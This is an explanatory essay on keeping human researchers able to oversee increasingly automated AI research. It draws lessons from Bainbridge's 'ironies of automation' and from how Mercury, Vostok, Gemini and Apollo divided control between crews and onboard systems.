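# Keeping people competent to oversee automated AI research: the record of crewed spaceflight

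## What does it take for a person to oversee an automated system?

Automation means using a machine to do work that a person could otherwise do. Under human oversight, the machine does nearly all of a job and a person stays on to catch its mistakes. Astronauts and cosmonauts have worked this way since 1961, aboard spacecraft that could largely fly themselves. AI researchers are moving into the same position, because companies now use AI for much of AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% for the share of Google's new code generated by AI. As AI writes more of the code, the researcher's job shifts towards checking it. Researchers then have to stay good enough to check work they seldom do any more, a difficulty space agencies have faced for decades.

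Chan and colleagues say that a person or organisation has oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors. The definition applies to a spacecraft with little change. An expert who can see that something is going wrong but has no say in it lacks oversight, and so does a manager who signs everything off without knowing what is in it. An organisation may also have capable reviewers and still skip the review to save money, so Chan and colleagues distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight that people actually achieve. They use the term "oversight gap" for the shortfall between the oversight a process needs and what it gets.

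### Four conditions

To exercise informed control over an automated system, a person needs the authority to intervene, a working means of doing so, enough information and time to judge the situation, and current skill. Authority and means together make up an override, which is the power and practical ability to stop or replace what the automation is doing.

An invented case shows how each can fail separately. A computer doses chlorine at a small town's waterworks, and Ines, the night operator, watches it. One night slime coats a sensor, which begins to read low, so the computer keeps adding chlorine to water that already has too much. If company rules reserve manual dosing for the day manager, who is asleep, Ines lacks the authority to act. Or she has the authority, but the manual switch works through the same computer, which has frozen. Or the switch works, but her screen shows only the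 coated sensor's reading, which is on target, and she learns of the trouble when a customer telephones. Or she has a second sensor, a working switch and permission to use it, but she last dosed water by hand four years ago. She cuts the flow too far, sees the chlorine level plunge and overcorrects, and by morning the town has received water with too little chlorine as well as water with too much.

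Ines is on duty in every version, so every version would satisfy a rule that requires only a human presence. AI researchers have encountered the same problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), points out that a user can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need judgment.

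Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw a similar list from the philosophy of moral responsibility. Their overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power includes both authority and means, and they warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where nobody takes account of what the overseer does. They include the ability to keep paying attention under self-control, and imagine a job monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles that is so dull that a normal person could not keep their mind from wandering.

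The two lists differ in two ways. The four conditions assume that the overseer wants to prevent harm, which is safe to assume of an astronaut whose life depends on the vehicle but less safe for some other overseers. Sterz and colleagues don't list skill separately, and it falls partly under knowledge and partly under the ability to follow through. Skill deserves its own heading here because an operator can lose it without anyone taking it away. An engineer can test a stop button in an afternoon and find it unchanged from last year, but the operator's skill may have changed a good deal in that time without any sign on the control panel.

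Lawmakers have written versions of these conditions into the European Union's AI Act. *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Article 14* covers the means of oversight, including the power to disregard or reverse an output and a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 survey by Green of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded, however, that people largely cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies can make flawed systems seem safer than they are. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence more mixed because there are documented cases of operators catching a machine's errors.

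### Dividing the work

How much an overseer has to do depends on which tasks engineers assign to people and which to machines, a decision they call function allocation. In 1951 a US National Research Council committee, planning for a national air traffic control system, listed what people and machines each do better. According to *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014), the list gave speed, power and consistency as strengths of machines, and generalizing from particular cases and coping with variation as strengths of people. The committee qualified the list because nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Critics have since objected that it encourages engineers to replace people with machines item by item. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies automation, thinks engineers usually take an even cruder approach, in which they automate as much as they can,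 regard the human as a disturbance to design out of the system, and leave people whatever tasks remain.

NASA had no systematic method either. Von Tiesenhausen (1982), in *An Approach Toward Function Allocation Between Humans and Machines*, a memorandum on plans for a space station, wrote that people had divided tasks between humans and machines "more often unconsciously and unrecorded" than deliberately. The guidance he gathered shows why the choice is hard. It includes monitoring equipment among the general roles of a person in a system. Yet one table ranks monitoring first among the jobs that favour machines, and the advice in another is to avoid giving anyone a task that demands sustained attention for more than about 20 minutes or consists of spotting rare events. He reached no firm answer on infrequent tasks, because the crew may have forgotten how to do them and automating them may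 cost too much. He would leave truly unlikely tasks to people, "if they are capable of doing them". He also listed the loss of astronauts' manual skills among the pitfalls of automation.

Allocation need not be all or nothing. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could share the control of remotely operated undersea vehicles, and their work gave engineers a scale known as the levels of automation. It has ten levels in the form that Cummings reprints. Four of them, moved to the waterworks, look like this:

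- At level 1 the computer gives no help, and Ines works out and sets every dose.
- At level 5 the computer proposes a dose and applies it only if Ines approves.
- At level 6 the computer applies the dose unless Ines vetoes it within a fixed time.
- At level 10 the computer doses the water and ignores Ines altogether.

If Ines is busy elsewhere, the system does nothing at level 5 but adds the chlorine at level 6.

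As Cummings notes, the scale mainly records who has the authority to make the final decision. It doesn't measure whether that person is fit to make it, so a process can be rated level 5 while a tired reviewer approves everything, which in practice is closer to level 10. Later researchers applied the levels separately to taking in information, thinking about it and acting on it, since one machine may do all of the sensing and none of the deciding. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic that such models may not describe what operators do in complex real systems. The levels are still useful for describing a design, but they are a poor guide to how well the person in it will perform.

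### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of what happens to a person overseeing an automated system is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The five-page paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It reports no experiment of its own, and its argument rests mostly on ordinary facts about memory and attention.

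Bainbridge's argument begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and inefficient, and so automates whatever can be automated. The designer's own mistakes later cause operating problems. More importantly, the designer still leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection chosen with little regard for whether one person can do them well. Bainbridge sorts these tasks into monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

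Taking over from an automated system requires practised skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one tends to overshoot the target and then overcorrect. Physical skill deteriorates without use, starting with the sense of how hard and when to act, so an expert who has spent some years watching a machine may now perform like a novice. Such an operator must wait to see the effect of each adjustment and, when the effect looks wrong, cannot easily tell whether the plant or the last adjustment caused it. Because people take over when something has already failed, they need more skill than usual at a time when their own has declined.

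Overseeing an automated system also requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is a long-term understanding of how the process behaves. People build this by acting and seeing what follows, since classroom teaching alone is not enough, and they can recall it easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators who now monitored them, and that later generations would not have those skills. The second is an up-to-date sense of what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it, but someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system starts without it.

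Watching an automated system may be harder than it sounds. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* describes a 1948 experiment in which the psychologist Mackworth asked British radar operators to spend two hours looking for errors in the sweep of a rigged clock. Their accuracy fell sharply after 30 minutes. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that people cannot watch for unlikely faults and that alarms must do it for them, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

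A company installs a computer to make certain decisions because it makes them faster and more accurately than a person, taking more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company chose the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task, it is hard to see why the operator's judgment of the results should be reliable.

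Bainbridge thought that some automated systems need no person in reserve. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers cannot make it reliable and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Her argument applies to processes that nobody can simply switch off, such as an aircraft in flight, and to failures slow enough for a person to affect the outcome. For these she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice in simulators. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence". Her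 last irony is that the automated systems that work best, and so rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

Some of the evidence Bainbridge cites suggests that automation can give an overseer time to think, even as it takes away practice. In one set of studies, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. In another, pilots reported planning less deeply with an autopilot when the weather or other surroundings were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Bainbridge also held that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. This matters for AI research, where a reviewer may have an afternoon to study a piece of code. That time avoids the hurry of a sudden takeover, but it doesn't replace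 knowledge that the reviewer has lost or never had.

Several recent papers apply the argument to AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses the worry that later generations, who hand a task to AI agents from the start, may never develop the expertise they would need to step in. Chan and colleagues similarly describe how researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the "ground-level understanding" of systems and code that they need to find errors. They also describe possible gains. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on oversight, and AI systems leave logs that make their work easier to audit than a colleague's. These losses and gains are possibilities rather than measured effects, and reasoning alone will not settle which are larger.

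Crewed spaceflight offers useful evidence because rival organisations, beginning with the American and Soviet programmes, repeatedly had to decide what the person aboard an automatic vehicle should do. They sometimes chose differently, and investigators examined the results, so it is often possible to trace what a crew could or could not do to a choice engineers had made years earlier.

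## How did Mercury and Vostok divide the work between person and machine?

The Soviet Vostok and the American Mercury were the first spacecraft to carry people. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth once in Vostok in April 1961, and six Americans flew in Mercury, one at a time, between May 1961 and May 1963. Engineers built both spacecraft to fly automatically and first tested them without a pilot. According to Ponomareva (1998), in *The Human Factor in Space Exploration*, both countries automated routine operations and reserved manual control for emergencies because they had some experience with automatic guidance but did not know whether a person could function in space.

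An astronaut could control far more of his spacecraft than a cosmonaut could. Vostok's control panel had 4 switches and 35 indicators, while Mercury's had 56 switches and 76 indicators, according to the historian Gerovitch in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*. In an emergency, a cosmonaut could take over two functions, pointing the spacecraft in the right direction and firing the retrorocket, which slowed it enough to fall out of orbit. For the astronaut's task, Gerovitch draws on a 1961 description by Robert Voas, who ran the astronauts' training. Among many other things, an astronaut could override the automatic system to separate from the booster, start an emergency escape, release the parachute, or drop a failed main parachute and open the spare.

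*The Pilot's Role During Mercury Systems Failures* (Boynton, 1964) describes how Mercury's overrides worked. The spacecraft had two sets of small thrusters, each with its own fuel. The automatic system used one set. The astronaut could command that set electrically with a hand controller, a mode called fly-by-wire, or work the other set through a mechanical linkage that needed no electricity. He could therefore still steer after the automatic system lost power, whereas Ines's manual switch at the waterworks froze along with her computer. A row of lights showed whether each major event had happened on time, and a button beside each light let him start the event himself. He could also stop the automatic sequence from doing something disastrous, such as dropping the retrorockets before they fired.

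### Why Vostok left so little to the cosmonaut

Soviet spacecraft designers usually gave weight as the reason Vostok was more automated than Mercury. Their rocket could put 4.5 tons into orbit, compared with 1.3 to 1.8 tons for Mercury, and they used the difference to carry duplicates of nearly every vital system. Ponomareva, who trained as a cosmonaut before writing about the programme's history, accepts much of this argument. In her account, Mercury couldn't carry so many spares, so its designers had to use the astronaut as the backup. Gerovitch objects that a designer with weight to spare could equally have used it for better manual controls. Duplicate automatic systems are the obvious choice only to someone who already trusts machines more than people. Konstantin Feoktistov, one of Vostok's leading designers, did think that way, and told the cosmonauts that automatic systems would do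 all the work "to avoid any accidental human errors". Yet Soviet designers also admitted that their equipment was too unreliable to fly without the duplicates.

Cosmonauts, including Ponomareva, tended to blame the designers' background. American spacecraft engineers came from aviation, where people trusted pilots, and Soviet ones came from artillery and rocketry, whose craft had never carried people. Gerovitch shows that this explanation doesn't fit the individual designers well. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, had begun with gliders, and two of his leading deputies had been prominent aircraft designers. When his bureau discussed lunar exploration in 1963, one of those deputies argued for automatic craft, and the rocket designer Mikhail Tikhonravov argued for piloted ones. Tikhonravov had even wanted Vostok's controls to be completely manual. Vostok's hand controller was designed by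 aviation specialists from an Air Force institute. They swapped two of the motions a pilot would expect, to suit the cosmonaut's position in the cabin. When Ponomareva noticed the swap during her training, her colleagues told her, wrongly, that "artillerymen" had built the controller.

Korolev wanted Gagarin to look at the equipment and touch nothing, while Vladimir Yazdovsky, the leading physician, wanted to give him more to do. Some accounts instead attribute Gagarin's limited role to doctors, who worried that a cosmonaut might not be able to think or act properly in orbit. Doctors did study that question.

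Gerovitch himself attributes Vostok's full automation to its having to serve as both a piloted spacecraft and an unpiloted spy satellite. In November 1958 the Soviet chief designers were choosing between an automatic reconnaissance satellite, a piloted spacecraft for a short ballistic flight and a piloted spacecraft for orbit. The satellite had obvious appeal for the military, the main customer of Korolev's bureau. Feoktistov, who wanted the orbital spacecraft, promised that it could also fly with nobody aboard and bring back a whole set of cameras instead of a small container of film. He then submitted the design as an automatic satellite. Some officials questioned why it carried voice radio, but he put them off and won approval.

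Korolev's engineers had finished Vostok's automatic control system by early 1960, and they started on manual control only after that. They were giving a person some of the functions of an existing machine, the reverse of what people usually mean by automation. Gerovitch therefore thinks the harder question is why Vostok had manual controls at all. The controls provided a backup and made the timing of descent more flexible, but their most important purpose was to reassure the cosmonaut. Boris Raushenbakh, whose department designed the control system, said that a cosmonaut had to be convinced he could save himself if the ground equipment and the automatic system both failed.

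The satellite explains why Vostok could fly without a cosmonaut better than it explains why the cosmonaut had so little to do. Mercury's designers also started from an automatic spacecraft, but they added far more manual functions. Gerovitch attributes this difference to the relative power of designers and crews.

### The lock on Gagarin's controls

On 3 April 1961, nine days before Gagarin's flight, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked a meeting of senior party officials how a cosmonaut would hold up mentally in orbit. Korolev had to give his personal assurances. His engineers also put a digital lock on the manual system for turning the spacecraft to its reentry attitude, so that a cosmonaut who lost his mental balance could not do any damage with it.

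The lock created a danger because a calm cosmonaut with a broken autopilot would also have to get past it. One proposal was to radio him the combination when he needed it, but Korolev thought the radio was more likely to fail than the autopilot. The designers decided to put the code in a sealed envelope in the cabin, so the lock could stop only someone too disturbed to open the envelope and enter three digits.

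Officially, Gagarin could override the automatic system only after opening an envelope that contained the code. Two colleagues broke this rule and told him the code before launch, because they thought the time lost opening the envelope might kill him in an emergency. Oleg Ivanovsky, who escorted him to the spacecraft, whispered that the code was 1-2-5, The Moscow Times (2011) reports, and Gagarin smiled and said that his instructor had already told him. During the flight, Gagarin only monitored and reported, and the automatic system brought him home.

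### How the astronauts gained a window

American engineers disagreed about the pilot's role as much as Soviet ones did. In 1959, the Army rocket team in Huntsville, Alabama, which supplied the booster for the first Mercury flights, thought of the astronaut as a passenger. Many aeronautical engineers in the Space Task Group, the NASA team that ran Mercury, wanted him to be as active as possible. The seven astronauts, all test pilots, worked with the group from April 1959. That October, one of them, Donald Slayton, argued publicly that the job needed an experienced test pilot. He was responding to military sceptics who wondered whether a trained chimpanzee would do as well.

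*Seven Astronauts-In-Training*, a chapter of NASA's history of Mercury, describes how each astronaut took on a technical specialty. Glenn worked on the cockpit layout and Virgil Grissom on the automatic and manual attitude controls, and their involvement affected the design of the cockpit, hatch and windows. The first Mercury spacecraft to carry an astronaut, Alan Shepard's in May 1961, had only small side ports. NASA's *Results of the Second U.S. Manned Suborbital Space Flight* records that the astronauts asked for a large window, and that Grissom's spacecraft had one when he flew in July. Grissom took over control of the spacecraft's attitude about three minutes after launch and fired the retrorockets himself. He then controlled its attitude by hand through reentry, using a new system in which the hand controller set how fast the spacecraft turned.

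*Machine-Rating the Men*, another part of the same history, reports that by mid-1960 the automatic equipment had caused so much trouble that Mercury's engineers began to think it simpler to train people towards perfection than to make machines work faultlessly. They had the astronauts practise in simulators until their responses were almost reflexive. Gagarin similarly described learning every switch until the movements became automatic. Both programmes therefore trained people to behave like reliable machines, although the main argument for having a person aboard was that they could cope with events nobody had planned for. Bainbridge later described the same contradiction in the training of plant operators.

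### What the flights showed

In February 1962, Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth. Several of the smallest thrusters in his automatic control system failed, and the system would have kept using larger thrusters that burned much more fuel. A similar fault had already forced controllers to end a chimpanzee's flight after two of its three planned orbits. Glenn steered by hand and completed all three of his planned orbits, and Boynton concludes that the flight would have ended early without him.

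During the same flight, an instrument indicated that Glenn's heat shield might be loose. The retrorocket pack was strapped over the shield, and the automatic sequence would normally have jettisoned the pack after use. Flight controllers and Glenn kept it on during reentry to hold the shield in place. A faulty switch had caused the indication, and Glenn would have been safe either way. Overriding the sequence was still sensible given what they knew, because a loose shield would probably have come off without the pack, and the spacecraft would have burned up.

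Gordon Cooper had a more serious failure on the last Mercury flight, in May 1963. On his nineteenth orbit, moisture caused short circuits in the automatic control system, which switched into its reentry mode too early and then lost power. The instruments that showed the spacecraft's orientation also failed. Cooper lined up the spacecraft at night by the stars, fired the retrorockets by hand, and steered using the view through the window, which the astronauts had requested, and the instruments that still showed how fast he was turning. He had practised with that combination only early in his training, but he landed about four miles from the recovery ship.

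Scott Carpenter's flight in May 1962 is the best evidence for the other side. He used a great deal of fuel on experiments and manoeuvres, and he accidentally fired the powerful thrusters six times. After two of his three orbits, both fuel tanks were less than half full, and he let the spacecraft drift for more than an hour to save what was left. Meanwhile, a sensor that measured how far the nose pointed up or down gave false readings. Neither Carpenter nor the ground clearly recognised the fault until late in the flight, which Boynton blames on a crowded flight plan.

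Carpenter discovered how large the error was during the countdown to retrofire. He switched to fly-by-wire in a hurry and forgot to turn off the other manual system, so for about ten minutes every movement used fuel from both tanks. While he corrected the nose's vertical angle, it swung sideways and was about 27 degrees off when the retrorockets started. He landed about 250 nautical miles beyond his target. Later analysis attributed about 175 of those miles to the sideways error, 60 to weak retrorockets and 15 to a three-second delay in firing. In the flight transcript published by Spacelog, he reports 20 percent of his fuel left in one tank and 5 percent in the other after retrofire, and soon afterwards that the manual tank was empty. He had to use the other tank to stop a slow tumble.

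Boynton nevertheless counts Carpenter's flight in favour of the pilot. Neither Mercury's automatic system nor a command from the ground could fire the retrorockets unless the sensors showed the spacecraft pointing within set limits. Only the pilot could bypass this restriction. With the faulty sensor, the readings might never have come within the limits, and the spacecraft might have stayed in orbit until its life support ran out. If the readings had come within the limits, Boynton estimates, an automatic retrofire would have missed the target by only about 50 nautical miles. Yet his summary says the landing error would undoubtedly have been much greater without Carpenter, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless the rockets had failed to fire on time. On Boynton's evidence, Carpenter was less accurate than the automatic system would have been, but he could fire the retrorockets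 when it might not have.

Overall, the Mercury record supports having a capable person aboard. NASA planned to use automatic control for retrofire on all four orbital flights, but only Walter Schirra, the third to fly, relied on it alone. Despite Carpenter's trouble, astronauts could also use less fuel than the automatic system, which used 5.8 pounds to turn Glenn's spacecraft around after launch. Schirra later did the same manoeuvre by hand with 0.3 pounds. However, Boynton worked for NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center, which had an interest in the pilot's importance, and some of his comparisons are with hypothetical pilots on flights that had carried none. The record also reflects Mercury's particular equipment, because its automatic system failed so often that almost any competent backup would look valuable.

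Soviet flights gave people fewer chances to prove themselves. Cosmonauts after Gagarin successfully tested Vostok's manual attitude control, and those on Vostok 3 and 4 tested whether a person could carry out military tasks in orbit. General Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of selecting and training cosmonauts for the Air Force, concluded that people, not automatic systems, had the central role in space. Vostok's engineers took the same flights mainly as proof that automatic systems were reliable. They gave manual control low priority when they adapted the spacecraft for larger crews, which caused serious difficulty on the Voskhod 2 flight of 1965.

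### Why launch escape was automatic

Even American engineers who favoured an active pilot gave machines much of the responsibility for escape during launch. Mercury's boosters were converted missiles, and missile designers had accepted rockets that would flip over and break apart if they lost thrust, since the warhead would miss its target anyway. A crew might then have no time to read an instrument, decide what was wrong and act. This case fits Bainbridge's rule that the response to a very fast failure must be automatic.

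In June 1959 Fred Brandner, an engineer on the Army rocket team, proposed an automatic escape system for the Redstone booster. A rocket has too many parts to monitor individually, and he thought that filling it with sensors would make it less safe. Since many faults lead to the same few results, his system would measure the rocket's attitude and speed of turning, its electrical supply and the pressure in its combustion chamber. If any of these went outside its limits, the capsule would separate from the booster and come down by parachute. Engineers developed another automatic system for the Atlas, the larger booster that put Mercury capsules into orbit.

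During a Mercury launch, the automatic system, the ground or the astronaut could each start an escape, and the astronaut kept that option for the rest of the flight. A fault in the automatic system's detector could end a healthy flight, and such false alarms happened more than once during Mercury's development. The engineers accepted this risk because a late escape could kill the astronaut.

### Who decided

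Reaction time gave engineers a fairly clear basis for dividing the work during launch, but weight, reliability and morale left them more choice. Boynton argues that using the pilot saved weight. When Schirra's suit overheated, for example, he cooled it by adjusting a valve by hand. Automatic or remote control could have done the same, but the equipment would have made the spacecraft heavier and more complicated. Reliability could favor either the pilot or the machine, depending on whether an engineer had more experience of unreliable equipment or more fear of unreliable people. Soviet officials eventually gave Gagarin equipment to check before launch and readings to write down and report, partly because doctors thought keeping busy would distract him from unpleasant feelings during the flight.

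These considerations do not fully explain why the two countries answered some similar questions differently. Cosmonauts, who descended from Vostok on personal parachutes, asked for manual control over the release of the backup and were refused. Gerovitch's *Construction of the Soviet Cosmonaut* contrasts this with the American astronauts, who asked for control of their capsule's backup parachute and got it. The parachutes were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but both crews wanted a way to save themselves if an automatic release failed.

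Gerovitch argues more broadly that the division of work on board had much to do with who held power on the ground. The Soviet Union had no single space agency, and Korolev's bureau influenced almost everything from the spacecraft to crew selection and flight control. The cosmonauts trained under the Air Force, had very little input into the design, and usually had to learn to use a spacecraft that others had already designed. The argument also helps explain the American result, because the astronauts and the engineers who set Mercury's requirements were both part of NASA. Glenn could discuss the cockpit with its designers while they were still changing it.

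## What did Gemini and Apollo crews do that the computer did not?

Mercury's pilots were most useful when automatic equipment failed. Piloting was part of the plan from the start on Gemini, the two-person spacecraft that NASA flew with crews in 1965 and 1966. Ponomareva writes that Gemini's designers gave priority to manual control in several phases of flight, including rendezvous and docking, and relied on the pilot's skill to make up for unreliable parts.

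Gemini crews navigated with a computer as well as by eye. In March 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott flew Gemini VIII to the Agena, an uncrewed target vehicle launched about 100 minutes before them. NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report, Gemini VIII* (1966) records nine manoeuvres over almost six hours. For the last part of the rendezvous, the onboard computer calculated what to do and the crew did it. They stopped 150 feet from the Agena, flew beside it for 36 minutes, and docked at about three-quarters of a foot per second.

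### The spin on Gemini VIII

About 27 minutes after docking, the joined vehicles began to roll and swing sideways. Armstrong stopped the motion with his hand controller, but it returned when he let go. According to NASA, the crew were out of radio contact with the ground and suspected the Agena first. Scott switched its systems off and on without effect. Gemini's own thruster fuel had fallen below 30 percent, a clue that the fault was in their own spacecraft, but the crew could not yet be sure. They undocked to save fuel and to find out which vehicle was at fault.

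Without the Agena's mass, Gemini spun faster, reaching about 300 degrees per second, or nearly one turn every second. The crew now knew that the fault was in their own spacecraft. Smithsonian Magazine (2021) reports that they could not turn off individual thrusters and were in danger of losing consciousness, so Armstrong shut down the entire main thruster system. He then stopped the spin with a separate set of thrusters around the nose, designed for reentry. Afterwards the crew traced the fault to thruster number 8, which had stuck on, probably because of a short circuit.

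The recovery used about three-quarters of the reentry thrusters' fuel, and mission rules then required the crew to return at once. They landed less than seven nautical miles from the planned point in their recovery area, but had performed only two of their ten experiments and had to give up a planned spacewalk.

Armstrong and Scott had the authority to act without asking the ground, a second set of thrusters that the fault had not affected, and the skill to use it while spinning. Their information was weaker than any of these. They had procedures for analysing malfunctions, but had to decide for themselves which vehicle to suspect, and chose the wrong one. Undocking made the spin worse, but it showed them where the fault was.

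### How the lunar module landed

By the time of Apollo, a computer could fly a complete landing on the Moon. In *Apollo Lunar-Descent Guidance*, Klumpp (1971) describes the system he designed and calls automatic flight its primary mode. The computer controlled the lander's attitude (the direction it pointed) and the thrust of its engine. Two astronauts stood side by side in the lander, called the lunar module. The commander, on the left, looked out of the window and made the decisions. The lunar module pilot, on the right, worked the computer's keyboard and read its numbers aloud.

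The computer ran a series of numbered programs during the descent. Program 63, or P63, handled braking. It began at an altitude of about 50,000 feet, with the lander moving at roughly 5,560 feet per second and its engine pointing forward. For most of the next eight minutes the crew could see little or nothing of the surface. They still had to authorise ignition by pressing a key, and later decide whether to let the landing radar correct the computer's estimate of altitude. On Apollo 11, the radar and the computer differed by about 2,900 feet. Mission Control and the crew judged this within the expected error, and Buzz Aldrin, the lunar module pilot, keyed in the command to accept the radar's readings.

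The approach program, P64, took over at about 7,400 feet on Apollo 11 and tilted the lander so that the commander could see the ground ahead. Klumpp and his colleagues chose a path that used more fuel than the most efficient one so that the commander could see the landing site and change it.

The Apollo commander's window had matching scales on its inner and outer panes. The computer displayed an angle, the lunar module pilot read it out, and the commander moved his head until the two scales lined up. He then looked past the mark for that angle to see where the computer was taking him. The computer turned the lander to keep that place in line with the scale. If he wanted to land elsewhere, he could tip his hand controller to move the target by a small fixed angle, and the computer would fly to the new spot. He could do this as often as he liked until the last few seconds of the approach.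 Klumpp compares the procedure to steering a car.

For the final descent, the Apollo 11 software offered three programs:

| Program | Who controlled attitude | Who controlled the engine |
|---|---|---|
| P65 | The computer, which removed all sideways and forward speed | The computer, which held a descent rate of 3 feet per second |
| P66 | The commander, with his hand controller | The computer, which held the descent rate the commander chose |
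| P67 | The commander | The commander, with a throttle |

In P66 the commander chose the descent rate with a small switch by his left hand. Each flick changed the rate by one foot per second, up to slow the descent and down to speed it up, and the computer adjusted the thrust to match. This spared him a difficult calculation, because tilting a lander to move sideways also reduces the part of the thrust that holds it up. Ragsdale, in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*, a memo for designers of future landers, says that P67 was too much work for pilots in simulations and that NASA abandoned it before Apollo 11.

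Even the hand controller worked through the computer. When the commander moved it, the computer's autopilot fired the thrusters to turn the lander at the rate he commanded. When he let go, the autopilot stopped the turn and held the lander steady.

### What Armstrong took over

In *Human Lunar Landing Experience On Project Apollo*, Eppler (2019) concludes that no Apollo commander ever flew the lander directly, without the computer in between. This contradicts a popular version of the first Moon landing, in July 1969, in which Armstrong switched off a failing computer and landed by himself. Eppler also found that people at NASA had lost track of how the landings worked. Some believed that the crew had done all the flying, and others that they had done none.

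Armstrong began overseeing the computer well before he touched the controls. *The First Lunar Landing* (Jones, 1995), an annotated transcript of the flight, explains how he and Aldrin had worked out a way to check their altitude with a stopwatch. The lower a spacecraft flies at a given speed, the faster the ground seems to pass. In their orbit, the altitude in thousands of feet was about 285 divided by the number of degrees a crater moved along the window scale each second, so at the planned 50,000 feet a crater should have moved 5.7 degrees per second. Their last measurement gave 51,000 feet. The method was rough, and Ragsdale puts the lander's true path about 5,000 feet lower than planned.

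Armstrong timed landmarks during the Apollo 11 descent and noticed that the lander was passing them early and would come down beyond its target. Eyles, who helped program the lander's computer, points out in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004) that the computer's estimate of its position did not include this error. Apollo 11 landed about four miles too far west. By the next flight, Apollo 12, better navigation had made the landmark check unnecessary. The crew trusted the navigation enough to fly the braking phase with their windows facing away from the Moon, and they arrived with their target crater straight ahead.

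Alarms from the overloaded computer kept Armstrong's attention inside the cabin until the lander was below 2,000 feet. He then saw from the window scale that the computer was steering the lander toward ground just short of a large crater, among rocks up to two or three metres across. At first he thought of landing there, because scientists would value samples from near a big crater, but he could not find a safe spot short of the crater.

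At about 650 feet, Armstrong moved a switch from automatic to attitude hold. The lander had been leaning back about 18 degrees to slow its forward motion. He brought it to within about 5 degrees of upright, so it braked less and passed over the crater at roughly 58 feet per second. At about 430 feet he used the descent-rate switch, which started P66. From then until touchdown he tilted the lander and chose how fast it sank, while the computer ran the engine.

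The detour accounted for nearly all of the 36 seconds that the engine fired beyond the plan. Armstrong landed with enough fuel for about 45 more seconds, of which he would have needed 20 to abort. Close to the surface, the exhaust blew out a moving sheet of dust that made it hard for him to judge his speed over the ground. He drifted backward and to the left, corrected the backward motion with control movements he called "possibly spasmodic", and was still sliding left when he touched down.

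### Six landings and what they prove

The other five commanders who landed on the Moon also used P66, usually from about 500 feet. None of them had to, because P65 was available on Apollo 11 and 12, and programmers later replaced it with an automatic version of P66 that removed the lander's horizontal speed.

In *Digital Apollo* (2008), David Mindell, a historian of technology at MIT, argues that how people combined the pilot and the computer matters more than which of them landed the spacecraft. In his view, the engineers, programmers and astronauts who argued over the design had settled much of the pilot's role before launch. A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* notes that Mindell wanted to make the debate over humans and machines more useful rather than take sides. Spitzmiller, reviewing the book for the National Space Society, agrees that the computer flew the landings people describe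 as manual, though he suspects Mindell of slightly favouring the machine.

The P66 landings fit Mindell's argument well, though a sceptic could say they show only what pilots like to do. All six commanders were trained pilots who had practised landing by hand, including in a jet-supported craft that imitated the lander. Their decision to take the controls is little evidence of whether the automatic landing would have failed.

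Armstrong's remarks support the sceptic. According to Eyles, Armstrong said before the flight that he did not plan to move the computer's target during the approach. Years later, Aldrin wondered whether a pilot could fly to a new spot and then let the computer stop the lander's remaining motion. Armstrong compared this to cruise control in a car, which people use more if they are used to it. The crew had not practised handing control back to the computer, so he had not been inclined to try it.

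The later commanders provide a better test. On Apollo 12, Pete Conrad had trouble removing his horizontal speed and nearly backed into a crater. Programmers at MIT responded with the automatic version of P66. Klumpp explains that a person cannot reliably remove horizontal speed by eye when dust hides the surface, while the computer did not need to see the ground. Yet Paul Fjeld, a contributor to Jones's transcript, says that every commander who had the new mode ignored it and flew much as Armstrong had, so habit and preference clearly influenced how they landed.

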